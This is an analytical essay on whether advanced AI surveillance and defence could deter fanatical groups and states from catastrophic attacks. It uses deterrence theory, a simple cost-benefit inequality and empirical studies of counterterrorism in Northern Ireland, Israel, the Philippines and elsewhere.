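# Whether advanced AI could deter catastrophic attacks by fanatics, and what concentrating that power does to stability

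## What it means to deter, and what AI could change

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making the act look worse to them than refraining. Governments have long used it on each other, and it became the main idea behind nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Scholars were already debating whether it also works on terrorists, especially those willing to die, well before very capable AI reopened the argument. Some people hope such AI could stop mass-casualty terrorism, and even wars, by making attacks hopeless, traceable or certain to bring punishment. Others answer that whoever held such a capability would frighten rivals into attacking first, or would abuse it at home.

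The hardest case for deterrence is a group of, say, a dozen people who want to kill as many others as they can, perhaps with an engineered disease, and who do not mind dying in the attempt. Suppose the state they plan to attack has far better AI than anyone else in the world, and uses it to search purchases and messages for signs of a plot, trace weapons back to their makers and help run its defences. Threatening to kill the attackers seems pointless, but convincing them that they will fail might help deter them. Every other government can also see these systems and has to guess how the state will use them.

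The dozen are fanatics in a fairly exact sense. An ideologically motivated actor is a person, group or government that uses or plans violence for a cause rather than for gain. The forum essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists three marks that distinguish fanatics: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Many violent people with a cause lack at least one of these. The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and its examples include the governments of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Some of its classifications are debatable, but the question of deterring fanatics clearly covers regimes as well as terrorist cells.

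### A threat and an offer

Deterrence requires an assurance as well as a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling uses the warning "One more step and I shoot". It deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't". If the gunman will fire anyway, stopping gains the listener nothing, and rushing him starts to look sensible.

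The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, define deterrence in a way that covers terrorists as well as states. A deterrence strategy combines a threat or action meant to raise the costs an adversary sees in some behaviour with an offer, spoken or not, of a different state of affairs if the adversary refrains. They add that the deterrer itself must impose the costs, at least in some circumstances, because otherwise talking someone out of an attack would count as deterring them.

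Glenn Snyder's 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense* named two ways to make an attack look bad to the attacker. *Deterrence by punishment* means threatening to harm something the attacker values if they attack. *Deterrence by denial* means convincing the attacker that the attack would fail or gain nothing. The lecture notes Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) call this distinction perhaps the most significant in the literature on nuclear deterrence. Against terrorists, Trager and Zagorcheva count both hardening targets and showing that the state will make no concessions to terror as denial, since an attack that kills people but wins nothing may still be a failure to its planners.

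Neither of these is the same as stopping an attack. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling separates brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength, from coercion, which influences the opponent's choices. He gives the example of a prison, which succeeds at keeping criminals off the streets if it holds many of them, but succeeds at scaring people out of crime if it is nearly empty.

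If a state's AI finds plots and the police secretly break them up, that saves lives but deters no one, because the next group will rate its chances as highly as the last one did. To deter plotters, the state has to reveal enough about its abilities to convince them they would fail, without teaching them how to evade the system.

According to Trager and Zagorcheva, deterrence also has two conditions, whether it works by punishment or denial. The target must understand the threat, and costs and benefits must have enough influence on its decisions. The target can be far from perfectly rational, but a threat is hopeless if the target cannot understand it, which Schelling compares to threatening a new puppy.

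Punishment needs more than that, because the deterrer must be able to reach something the target values more than what it expects to gain from attacking. The target must also believe that the deterrer will punish it if it attacks and hold back if it doesn't. All of this depends on the two sides sharing some interest, if only in avoiding the worst outcome. Schelling points out that if each side's pain were the other's greatest delight, they would just go on hurting each other. A group whose whole aim is mass death comes close to this case, and such groups are one reason many analysts have dismissed deterrence against terrorists, whom they consider too irrational, too motivated or too hard to find.

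### The deterrence inequality

The threat and the offer fit into one line of arithmetic. An actor attacks when

p·B − (qa − qr)·C > R

where

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds;
- B is the value of success to the actor;
- qa is the chance of punishment after attacking;
- qr is the chance of punishment even after refraining;
- C is the cost of that punishment to the actor;
- R is the value of the life on offer for refraining.

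The line above comes from comparing two options. Attacking is worth p·B − qa·C, which is the chance of success times its value, minus the expected punishment. Refraining is worth R − qr·C, which is the value of the life on offer, minus the expected punishment that comes anyway. The actor attacks when attacking is worth more, and moving qr·C to the other side gives the line above. All six quantities are the actor's own estimates, so even an excellent defence doesn't change p if the actor has never heard of it.

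Suppose, purely for illustration and in arbitrary units, that B is 100, p is 0.3, qa is 0.6, qr is 0.1, C is 40 and R is 15. The attack is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 to the actor, and the threat subtracts (0.6 − 0.1) × 40 = 20. That leaves 10, which is less than 15, so the actor refrains.

Now suppose the actor comes to believe that the state may well come after it whatever it does, and qr rises to 0.5. The state is as strong and as likely to retaliate as before, but the threat now subtracts only (0.6 − 0.5) × 40 = 4, leaving 26, so the actor attacks. If qr rose above qa, say because striking first might cripple the state's ability to hit back, the term would change sign and the fear of punishment would become a reason to attack. Schelling saw this danger in surprise attack, where an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more incentive to strike, and to strike sooner.

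Fanaticism also changes the calculation by raising B. If B is 1,000 instead of 100 and the other original numbers stay the same, the threat still takes away 20 and refraining is still worth 15, so the actor holds back only if p·B is below 35. The chance of success must then be below 3.5%, compared with 35% when B was 100. Better retaliation barely helps here, because even certain punishment (qa = 1) would raise the threshold only to 5.1%.

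That still assumes that C, the fanatic's loss from punishment, is 40. For the dozen people who do not mind dying, C may be close to zero. In that case qa and qr no longer matter, and the group attacks whenever p·B exceeds R. With B at 1,000 and R at 15, it attacks if its chance of success is above 1.5%. If the life on offer is also worth nothing to the group, R is zero and any chance of success is enough. The state can then still stop the attack, but it can deter the group only by persuading it that it has no chance.

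*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) contains the nearest published version of the formula. In this model, an aggressor holds back if the benefit of winning times the chance of winning, minus the cost of fighting, is less than the payoff from leaving things as they are. Denial lowers the chance of winning, and punishment raises the cost of fighting.

Nakao then works out how a defender with a fixed budget should divide it. A little spending on denial achieves almost nothing, since a much weaker force rarely beats a stronger one. Further spending achieves a lot before returns fall off. Spending on punishment has a steady return throughout. So a weak defender should spend everything on punishment, a middling one should spend everything on denial, and a dominant one should spend on both.

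A state with far better AI than everyone else would presumably be the dominant kind, and in this model every addition to its strength makes an attack less likely. This result depends on the model having no counterpart to qr, which means extra strength can never scare anybody into attacking. Trager and Zagorcheva describe the same mistake in Cold War thinking about whether more nuclear weapons help to deter a first strike. More weapons can't weaken the threat, but they may give their owner more reason to strike first, which makes the offer of peace harder to believe and gives the other side a reason to strike first itself.

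### Where AI enters

In late 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, does not yet exist.

The opening case also assumes *concentrated capability*, meaning that one state, company or small group has far stronger AI than everyone else. This is different from superintelligence, which several rivals could reach at about the same time. A big enough lead with lesser systems might also matter a great deal. The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough power to get one's way against all rivals and to keep that position.

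Each proposed use of AI affects particular terms of the inequality. Surveillance that finds plots early lowers p. So do defences such as screening orders for dangerous materials, repairing vulnerable software and speeding up a vaccine. A vaccine that arrives in time may also shrink B, since a successful release would then kill fewer people. Better attribution (establishing who carried out or sponsored an attack) raises qa. AI can do much less to change C and R, because what an actor minds losing depends mostly on the actor, and a life worth refraining for has to come through politics.

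The last term, qr, rises when people fear the deterrer whatever they do. But one system can change several terms at once. Surveillance good enough to find a hidden laboratory can also find dissidents, or a rival's missile submarines. With B at 100, as in the first set of numbers, new surveillance that cuts p from 0.3 to 0.2 and changes nothing else lowers the left side from 10 to 0, so the actor is more firmly deterred. If the same surveillance also raises qr to 0.5, the left side is 20 − 4 = 16. That is just above 15, so the actor attacks even though the state has become better at stopping attacks.

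Political scientists have found something like this effect in the dealings of strong states. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that threats are more likely to work when paired with a believable promise of restraint. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, while a reputation for restraint makes its promises more believable. Monteiro applies this to the United States in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges*. During the Cold War, Moscow could answer any unprovoked American attack with catastrophe, so Washington hardly needed to promise not to launch one. Weaker enemies can't retaliate on that scale, so they feel vulnerable even if they comply and are less inclined to do so. Pauly writes in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and that they often fail because the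 target expects to suffer even if it gives in.

The one-in-three figure does not apply directly to deterring attacks. Pauly's cases are efforts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear programmes, and it is usually harder to make someone act than to stop them from acting. One reason, from Schelling, is that a deterrer confirms its promise every day that the other side stays put and nobody shoots, whereas someone who has just surrendered a weapon can only hope that no further demand follows. So qr probably starts lower in deterrence. But that reassurance depends on a record of restraint, which a state that has only just acquired an overwhelming new capability does not yet have.

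How much qr matters also depends on how much a potential attacker has to lose. It hardly matters to the dozen people who do not mind dying, because their C is close to zero. A rival government has a country to lose, and if its C is 1,000, each rise of 0.1 in qr lowers the deterrent by 100 points. The same build-up of AI could therefore discourage the terrorists, by lowering p, while giving a nuclear-armed neighbour a reason to attack.

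Views on these questions fall into several camps. Some people want a responsible state or alliance to get far ahead in AI and use the lead to keep the peace. Others expect rivals to attack before anyone gains such a lead, and some of them favour Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Advocates of restraint want a leading power to show rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival even if it could. Others would rely less on scaring attackers and more on building defences and keeping dangerous materials and tools out of attackers' hands. Still others worry most about who ends up in control. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, for example, warns that fanatics could get hold of advanced AI themselves, possibly through a coup.

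## Which ideologically motivated actors respond to threats

Better surveillance and more certain retaliation can deter only people who care whether they fail or are punished. After September 11, 2001, many analysts decided that terrorists cared about neither, and the Bush administration wrote in its 2002 National Security Strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against them. The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva identify and reject three arguments behind this view: that terrorists are irrational, that they want their goals too badly to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" at which a state could retaliate. Their replies are mostly convincing for organised groups with political aims, but much less so for lone attackers and doomsday cults.

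### Three arguments against deterring terrorists

The weakest objection to deterring terrorists is that they are irrational. Terrorist groups usually rank their goals and pick tactics to suit them. The political scientist Robert Pape found that groups took up even suicide bombing because it had worked so well at forcing concessions from democracies. Groups also sometimes put interest ahead of doctrine, as al-Qaida did when it decided to cooperate with Iraqi Baathists against the United States. They may not be coolly rational, but deterrence only requires that costs and benefits sway them enough. Trager and Zagorcheva claim this only for groups, not for every member, and someone who acts alone has no colleagues to veto a bad plan.

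Terrorists are harder to deter the more they value their political goals over everything else, such as life, liberty and property. A state has little to threaten a bomber with if he wants to die for the cause. But a large attack also needs leaders, financiers, people who arrange travel and documents, and a population that shelters them all. Financiers have assets to lose, and some of them are less fanatical than the people they pay for. A government that sponsors terrorists has a country to lose and can expect the response to grow with the size of the attack, so it may get away with backing small attacks but not dare to back a huge one.

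A threat that would fail on the day of an attack can still deter a fanatic early in the plot, when success is less likely. The September 11 plotters spent years recruiting, raising money, getting visas and learning to fly, and at the start of such a process nobody knows whether it will work. In the earlier example, success is worth 1,000 to the fanatic and refraining is worth 15. If the threat of punishment subtracts 20, it won't stop an attack that has a 30% chance of success, because 300 − 20 is still far above 15. Years earlier, when the chance may have been only 3%, the plan was worth 30 without the threat and 10 with it, so the same threat would have stopped the fanatic from starting. However, early preparations are often the hardest to detect.

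When people will run any personal risk, a state can still threaten their cause. This can work because most terrorist groups care more about a local quarrel than about any distant enemy. *Policing Terrorism* (LaFree 2012) describes a study by LaFree and two colleagues of 53 foreign groups that the US State Department considered the most serious threats to the United States. The groups were linked to nearly 17,000 attacks, and only 3% of those were aimed at American targets. A faraway power can therefore threaten to take sides in the local war, or offer to stay out of it.

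Having no "return address" also protects a group from threats less than it seems to. States do find members of hidden groups when they make it a priority. Even when they can't, they can make a group's goals harder to reach by arming the government it is fighting or blocking its fundraising. Trager and Zagorcheva add that people who care intensely about a cause hate to run even small risks with it. This assumes the cause still has prospects. If a group thinks it has already lost, a state can't deter it by threatening its cause. Retaliation that kills bystanders can also win the group recruits, and some groups attack in the hope of provoking it.

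A state with many enemies can't retaliate against all of them at once, but it can promise to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to look less dangerous than the others. This threat might be reasonably effective at keeping ordinary terrorist groups from seeking weapons of mass destruction, since doing so would be the fastest way to become the main target.

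### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

*Deterring Terrorism* uses as its main test case the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The group was highly motivated and kept fighting after the Philippine army overran its main base, Camp Abubakar, in 2000. According to Western and Asian intelligence sources, it had opened that camp to foreign jihadists at Osama bin Laden's request.

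After September 11, the US and Philippine governments threatened to put the MILF on the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. Meanwhile, the Philippine government was willing to negotiate over many of the group's political demands. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian terrorist network. In 2003 the American ambassador warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah. The MILF later gave the Philippine army intelligence and even operational support against other militants.

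Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region. In a 2002 operation, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers killed several hundred Abu Sayyaf members. Most of the group's leaders survived, it moved to another island, and the bombings continued.

The comparison is imperfect. Abu Sayyaf lived mainly off ransoms, so by the paper's theory it should have been easier to deter than the MILF, but nobody tried the same bargain with it. Peace talks with the MILF had also begun before 2001, and reports that it was still working with Jemaah Islamiah continued into 2003. Still, the case shows fairly well that a group can have strong reasons to turn away more dangerous allies. The two governments seem to have deterred the MILF from sheltering people with global aims, though not from fighting its own war. Denying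 shelter matters because anyone planning a catastrophic attack needs somewhere to work.

Political scientist Alex Wilner's 2015 book *Deterring Rational Fanatics* adds delegitimisation to punishment and denial. This means attacking the beliefs a group uses to justify its violence, ideally through people its supporters respect. It lowers B in the inequality, because an attack that disgusts the group's own supporters is worth less to the group. Al-Qaida's leaders worried about this. In 2005 its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to its commander in Iraq that filmed killings of hostages were eroding Muslim support for the group. If the state imposes no penalty itself, delegitimisation is persuasion rather than deterrence in the strict sense, but it may be the only pressure that influences people who think God has ordered the attack.

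### What still moves each kind of actor

In a 2024 review of attempts to apply deterrence to terrorism, the research company NSI stresses that analysts must define their level of analysis and match the means of influence to the result they want. The question "Can terrorists be deterred?" is too broad to allow either. The table sorts ideologically motivated actors by which terms of the inequality still have some influence on them.

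| Actor | What still moves it | What hardly moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Group with a constituency | The chance of success (p), harm to its cause (C), a better life for its people (R) | Threats to individual members |
| Financiers and suppliers | The chance of punishment (qa) and its cost (C) | Appeals to the cause, if they are in it for money |
| People ready to die for a sacred value | Harm to family or cause (C), respect for the value (R), sometimes p | Threats to their own lives, offers of money |
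| Apocalyptic cult | The chance of success (p), fear of exposure while it prepares | The life on offer (R), since it expects the world to end |
| Nihilistic individual | The chance of success (p) | Nearly everything else |
| Fanatics who govern a state | The loss of the state (C), fear of attack whatever they do (qr) | Losses among their own population |

The last three rows are the hard cases, for different reasons. A cult that expects the world to end has little reason to value a better future in it, and may want the destruction for its own sake. A nihilist has no followers to protect and no demands to negotiate over. Fanatics in government have plenty to lose, but they also have armies and laboratories, so a single failure of deterrence would be a disaster.

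Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known apocalyptic case. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a catastrophic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The group had trained scientists, a great deal of money and tens of thousands of members, many of them in Russia. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. Then it turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its 1994 attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people, and its attack on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killed more than a dozen and injured thousands.

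Even Aum paid attention to the risk of getting caught. On January 1, 1995, a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its main compound, and the group stopped production and destroyed most of its stock. The men who later attacked the subway had getaway drivers waiting, so they weren't planning to die. But Aum launched that attack in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid and hoped to disrupt it. Punishment after refraining (qr) had come to look about as likely as punishment after attacking (qa), so the threat of punishment no longer deterred them. The hurry probably saved lives, since the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude.

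Nihilistic individuals are even harder to deter with threats. Since 2025 American prosecutors have used the label "nihilistic violent extremist" for people who act out of hatred of society at large and want it to collapse. A case without an ideological motive shows the limits of threats. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. His death put him beyond punishment. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, but the door also kept the captain out, which shows that a defence against one attacker can help another.

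Serious attempts at mass destruction have been very rare. The Global Terrorism Database listed more than 98,000 attacks between 1970 and 2010, and fatal attacks were much less common than non-fatal ones. The deadliest, on September 11, killed nearly 3,000 people. Aum and al-Qaida are among the very few non-state groups known to have worked for years on weapons that might kill far more.

Catastrophic attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale, or because hardly anyone who wants to is able to. Aum had the will and the money but still failed with its biological weapons, which suggests that inability is at least part of the explanation. In that case, the rarity of these attacks is less comforting if AI makes expertise easy to get. There have also been too few attempts to measure directly how well threats deter them, so the best available evidence comes from ordinary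 terrorism.

### Measuring deterrence and backlash

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) used a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate how the risk of a new attack changed after each of six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops in 1972, preceded a clear fall in that risk. Three measures preceded a rise. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance lists these as internment (the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects), a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals while giving local police responsibility for security, and the killing of three IRA operatives in Gibraltar. The other two measures seem to have made no difference.

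Motorman may have reduced attacks by taking away the Provisional IRA's safe ground rather than by deterring its members. In the early 1970s the group practically controlled several neighbourhoods in Belfast and Derry, according to *A nasty victory*, a study that stresses the importance of force in the British campaign. Motorman sent troops in to take those areas back. The political background was also changing during all six measures, so it is hard to attribute a rise or fall in attacks to any one of them. The three rises are still a strong reason not to assume that harsher treatment reduces attacks.

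Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, studied far more events. They used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles and had assistants correct the results, which yielded 6,070 Israeli government actions between 1987 and 2004, most of them towards Palestinians. They placed each action on a seven-point scale from full concession to deadly repression. Then they compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks (1,208 in total) in the following month, controlling for attacks in the previous four months.

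Israeli repression did not reduce attacks in any of the three periods the paper covers. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the paper's estimates imply that each extra repressive action was followed by about 2% more attacks the next month, and each extra conciliatory action by about 5% fewer. Before then, a few conciliatory actions were associated with more attacks, and a larger number with fewer. The paper suggests that Palestinians may have doubted Israel's sincerity when it made only a few gestures. Steps that helped Palestinians in general, such as announcing a troop withdrawal, generally did better than favours to militants, such as releasing prisoners.

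This is evidence about the inequality's R, the value of the life on offer. Threats against an individual bomber barely affect what the movement hopes to gain, whereas better prospects for the population can reduce support for the movement. Surprisingly, conciliation had its most direct effect during the Second Intifada, when Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, both religious groups, carried out most of the attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth infer that such groups may be more sensitive to public opinion than people often assume.

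Israel took at least one repressive action in every month of the study, so the data can't show what concessions without any repression would do. A government may also crack down when it expects attacks, which would make repression look less effective than it is, and controlling for earlier attacks only partly corrects for this. The results apply poorly to a dozen people secretly making a pathogen, who don't need public support, but better to the neighbours who might report them.

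*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) comes closest to testing whether threats can deter people who intend to die. It compares two kinds of Israeli house demolition during the Second Intifada. In punitive demolitions, the army destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide attackers and others it held responsible for violence against Israelis. In precautionary demolitions, it destroyed houses because of their location, such as near a border or an army post, regardless of what their owners had done. The study counts how many of 150 suicide attackers came from each of 16 Palestinian districts each month, and compares each district with itself over time.

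A typical increase in punitive demolitions in a district (one standard deviation, or about two houses) led to 11.7% fewer suicide attackers from that district in the next month. A similarly scaled increase in precautionary demolitions was associated with 48.7% more. So it matters a lot whether people can see a link between their actions and what happens to them. If the army may demolish your family's house whether or not you attack, qr is high and refraining doesn't protect the house.

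The finding also shows that someone ready to die can have a nonzero C, because many such people care what happens to their relatives. Israeli officials cite cases in which relatives of recruits contacted the army to stop an attack and save their homes, although these are anecdotes. Punishing a family for a relative's crime is plainly unjust, and human rights organisations have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the policy is a war crime.

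The effect was also small. With 150 attackers spread over 1,008 district-months, an 11.7% reduction means about one fewer attacker for every 57 district-months with the extra demolitions. The effect faded over the following months, and demolitions in other districts had no significant effect. The data cover only suicide attacks, so Benmelech and colleagues can't rule out that other kinds of attack increased. A threat that deters about one attacker in nine can be worthwhile against a campaign of bombings, but it is far from enough against a single attack that might kill millions.

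Averaging partly explains why this differs from the finding that repression never helped. Dugan and Chenoweth put arrests, curfews, raids and missile strikes into one category, so a modest benefit from one carefully aimed measure could easily disappear in the average. But aiming at the guilty doesn't guarantee fewer attacks, since they found that attacks became more frequent after targeted repression in the quieter years of the 1990s. Indiscriminate force doesn't always backfire, either. They cite Jason Lyall's study of Chechnya, in which it reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. At most, these studies support the view that punishment works better when it depends on behaviour, and that its effects are often small or brief.

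A group that has been quiet may also just be waiting. Trager and Zagorcheva call this temporary deterrence and warn that it can make a state complacent while the group prepares a bigger attack. Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad in 2022 and 2023, and many Israeli officials thought they had deterred it. It attacked on October 7, 2023. Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, lists this with earlier failures in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. He argues that repeated retaliation combined with strong defences can trap a state in a war of attrition, which suits the weaker side. Hamas governed Gaza and had a great deal to lose there, so holding territory that Israel could retaliate against was not enough to deter it.

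### When an offer makes things worse

A *sacred value* is something a person refuses to trade for any material benefit, such as a holy place or a right to a homeland. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments on how Israelis and Palestinians respond to proposed compromises over such values. Adding a material incentive to a compromise increased violent opposition to it. Violent opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

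The anthropologist Scott Atran, writing for the Library of Social Science (2018), reports similar work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The incentives included large amounts of money and guarantees of a life free from political violence. Those guarantees are close to what R stands for in the inequality. A more generous offer can therefore make people defending a sacred value more likely to attack, presumably because it looks like a bribe. An offer does help when the other side gives up something it also holds dear.

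These experiments measured what people said about violence, not whether they committed any. Most people who voice support for violence never take part in it, so the results are better evidence about the public around a violent group than about the few who would release a pathogen. They do show that deterrers can weaken their own offer by choosing the wrong kind of incentive.

Ginges and Atran go further and argue that self-interested calculation does not adequately explain political violence and self-sacrifice, because people sometimes follow principles even when the prospects are bad. Denial would fail along with punishment if everyone involved in an attack acted this way, since a martyr may not care much whether the bomb goes off, but planners generally do care and tend to avoid wasting recruits' lives. Al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because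 it thought they were easier targets than better-guarded sites in the Middle East. Denial can therefore help deter organised groups from attacking a particular target, though defending one target well may only lead them to attack a softer one.

### Fanatics who govern

According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanaticism worsens most of the common causes of war. Sacred values and hatred of the enemy can rule out a compromise that both sides would otherwise prefer to fighting. Overconfidence leads fanatics to expect victories they won't get, and some welcome war instead of seeing it as a destructive last resort. Other states can easily believe a fanatical government's threats, because it seems not to mind the harm it would suffer by carrying them out, but they have trouble believing its promises, because it regards compromise with evil as betrayal.

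Hitler, for example, promised in a Berlin speech in September 1938 that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and within six months his army was in Prague. Once a government has broken a promise like that, its neighbours have less reason to leave it alone, even when it is quiet. The government knows this, so it expects an attack whatever it does, and qr rises. Distrust of the fanatic's promises can therefore make the deterrer's promise not to attack less credible, even if the deterrer means it.

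Imperial Japan in 1945 is a good test of whether any threat can move a fanatical government. Its military was sending pilots on suicide missions and preparing civilians to resist an invasion. The firebombing of Tokyo in March had killed around 100,000 people without bringing surrender. On August 9, three days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and hours after the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria, the six members of Japan's Supreme War Council still split evenly over surrender terms. Three would surrender if Japan could keep its emperor. The other three also wanted limits on any occupation and the right for Japan to disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals. News of a second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki, reached them during the meeting. Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock in favor of surrender, and a group of officers then attempted a coup to stop his surrender broadcast.

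Historians still argue about why Japan surrendered in 1945. Sadao Asada gives most weight to the atomic bombs and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa to the Soviet invasion. Pape argues that Japan's leaders gave in because they no longer believed they could defend the home islands, which would make it a case of denial and not punishment. The American terms also mattered, because the reply of August 11 put the emperor under the Allied commander but did not abolish the throne. The peace faction could therefore claim to have saved what it held sacred. The decision to yield was still a narrow one, even after Japan had lost its navy and large parts of its cities. The surrender was also not deterrence in the strict sense. When the United States did try to restrain Japan, by cutting off its oil in 1941, Japan's leaders decided to attack while they still had fuel.

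Other ideological governments have been much more careful. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it. Mao spoke of how many people would survive a nuclear war, yet during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 he ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships. Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988 and compared it to drinking poison. Nazi Germany never used its nerve agents on the battlefield, partly for fear of retaliation in kind, but it murdered millions of people who could not retaliate, many of them with gas.

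These leaders may have backed down because they needed a state to carry out their plans, and some of them were willing to wait because they believed they would win in the long run. Hitler believed that time was against Germany. He told his generals in August 1939 that Germany could hold out for only a few more years, and he invaded Poland the following week. Perhaps the leaders who backed down weren't true fanatics, or at least not at the time. But if everyone who backs down stops counting as a fanatic, then "fanatics can't be deterred" is true by definition and can't help predict who will respond to threats.

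*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes about 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69% of the total, to fanatical actors, and 16% to non-fanatical ones. The paper describes many of its classifications as uncertain, but a lot of them would have to be wrong to reverse a gap that large.

The choice of what to count matters more. Starting in 1800 leaves out most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people by their estimate, and counting only intentional killing leaves out famines that governments made worse. In the Indian famine of 1876–78, more than five million people died while British officials let grain exports continue. Those officials believed in free trade firmly enough to let people starve for it, though they were not fighting anything like a holy war against an evil enemy.

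Even the essay's list of the ten worst atrocities includes two that it does not attribute mainly to fanaticism. It attributes Leopold II's rule over the Congo mostly to greed and the First World War mostly to geopolitical competition. Leopold should have been easy to deter, since he wanted money and had a throne to lose. But the Congolese could not threaten him, and the governments that could threaten him took more than twenty years to force him to give up the colony. The governments that went to war in 1914 knew they faced large armies and fought anyway.

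## Finding plots before they are carried out

Nihilists and members of doomsday cults may care about almost nothing except whether their attack will work. To stop them, a state usually has to find the plot while they are still buying supplies, exchanging messages and renting rooms. AI already helps police and intelligence agencies do this, and much better AI might let them watch nearly everyone. How much safer that would make people depends on how often the system flags innocent people and how often it misses a real plot.

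### From data to intervention

Agencies first collect data, such as tips from the public, intercepted messages, travel records and social media posts. They link records that concern the same person or plot, score people or purchases by how suspicious they look, and have officers review those with the highest scores. If the officers are worried enough, they may talk to the suspect, arrest someone, or disrupt the plot in another way, such as by seizing materials or warning a supplier.

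AI helps with collection mainly by making speech, pictures and foreign languages searchable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes systems that transcribe and translate phone calls and calculate a threat score. The FBI uses computer vision to read number plates and follow faces through large collections of video. Footage that once took nearly a year to analyse now takes about two days, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities*.

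Linking records by hand is hard because each one may look innocent until someone connects it to the others. If a dozen people were planning to release a disease, one might rent a laboratory, another might order equipment, and a third might write online about the end of the world.

Police already use AI for simpler kinds of linking. In June 2026, 28 officers and experts from 11 countries met in Tunis and extracted 108,076 images of faces from material published by jihadist groups. AI tools removed duplicates and poor-quality images, leaving 6,362 for a facial recognition system. Trained staff checked the system's output, and the operation identified 126 suspects, according to INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026).

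The FBI's public tip line is a good example of AI scoring followed by human review. It gets four or five thousand calls and emails a day, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) describes how AI transcribes each call, summarises the threat, looks for similar tips and assigns a "lead value", so that examiners, who still assess every tip, see the most alarming ones first.

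The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says this sorting helped prevent a massacre at a school in North Carolina. He also told an interviewer that a tip from technology companies working with the bureau had prevented a school shooting in New York, The Jerusalem Post reported. Both claims may be true, but they come from the official in charge of the programme, and neither shows that the FBI would have missed the attacker without AI.

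Good intelligence work stops some attacks. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reports that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, and the police disrupted 19 late-stage plots between the start of 2020 and October 2025, and intervened in hundreds of less developed ones. A year later, MI5's head said that investigating a 13-year-old right-wing extremist in Britain had helped another country prevent a lethal attack, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. But these successes came from all of the agencies' work, and it's impossible to tell how many depended on AI.

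The FBI's use of AI is growing quickly. It listed 19 uses in 2024 and 50 in 2025 (FedScoop, 2026), and by August 2026 it had approved 139. Outsiders know little about many of them, partly because the Department of Justice left some information it considers too sensitive out of its *AI Inventory* (2025). Intelligence agencies are even more secretive, so Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and official statements. It infers that agencies probably use AI to map relationships, predict people's movements and pick intelligence targets.

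### The vulnerable world hypothesis

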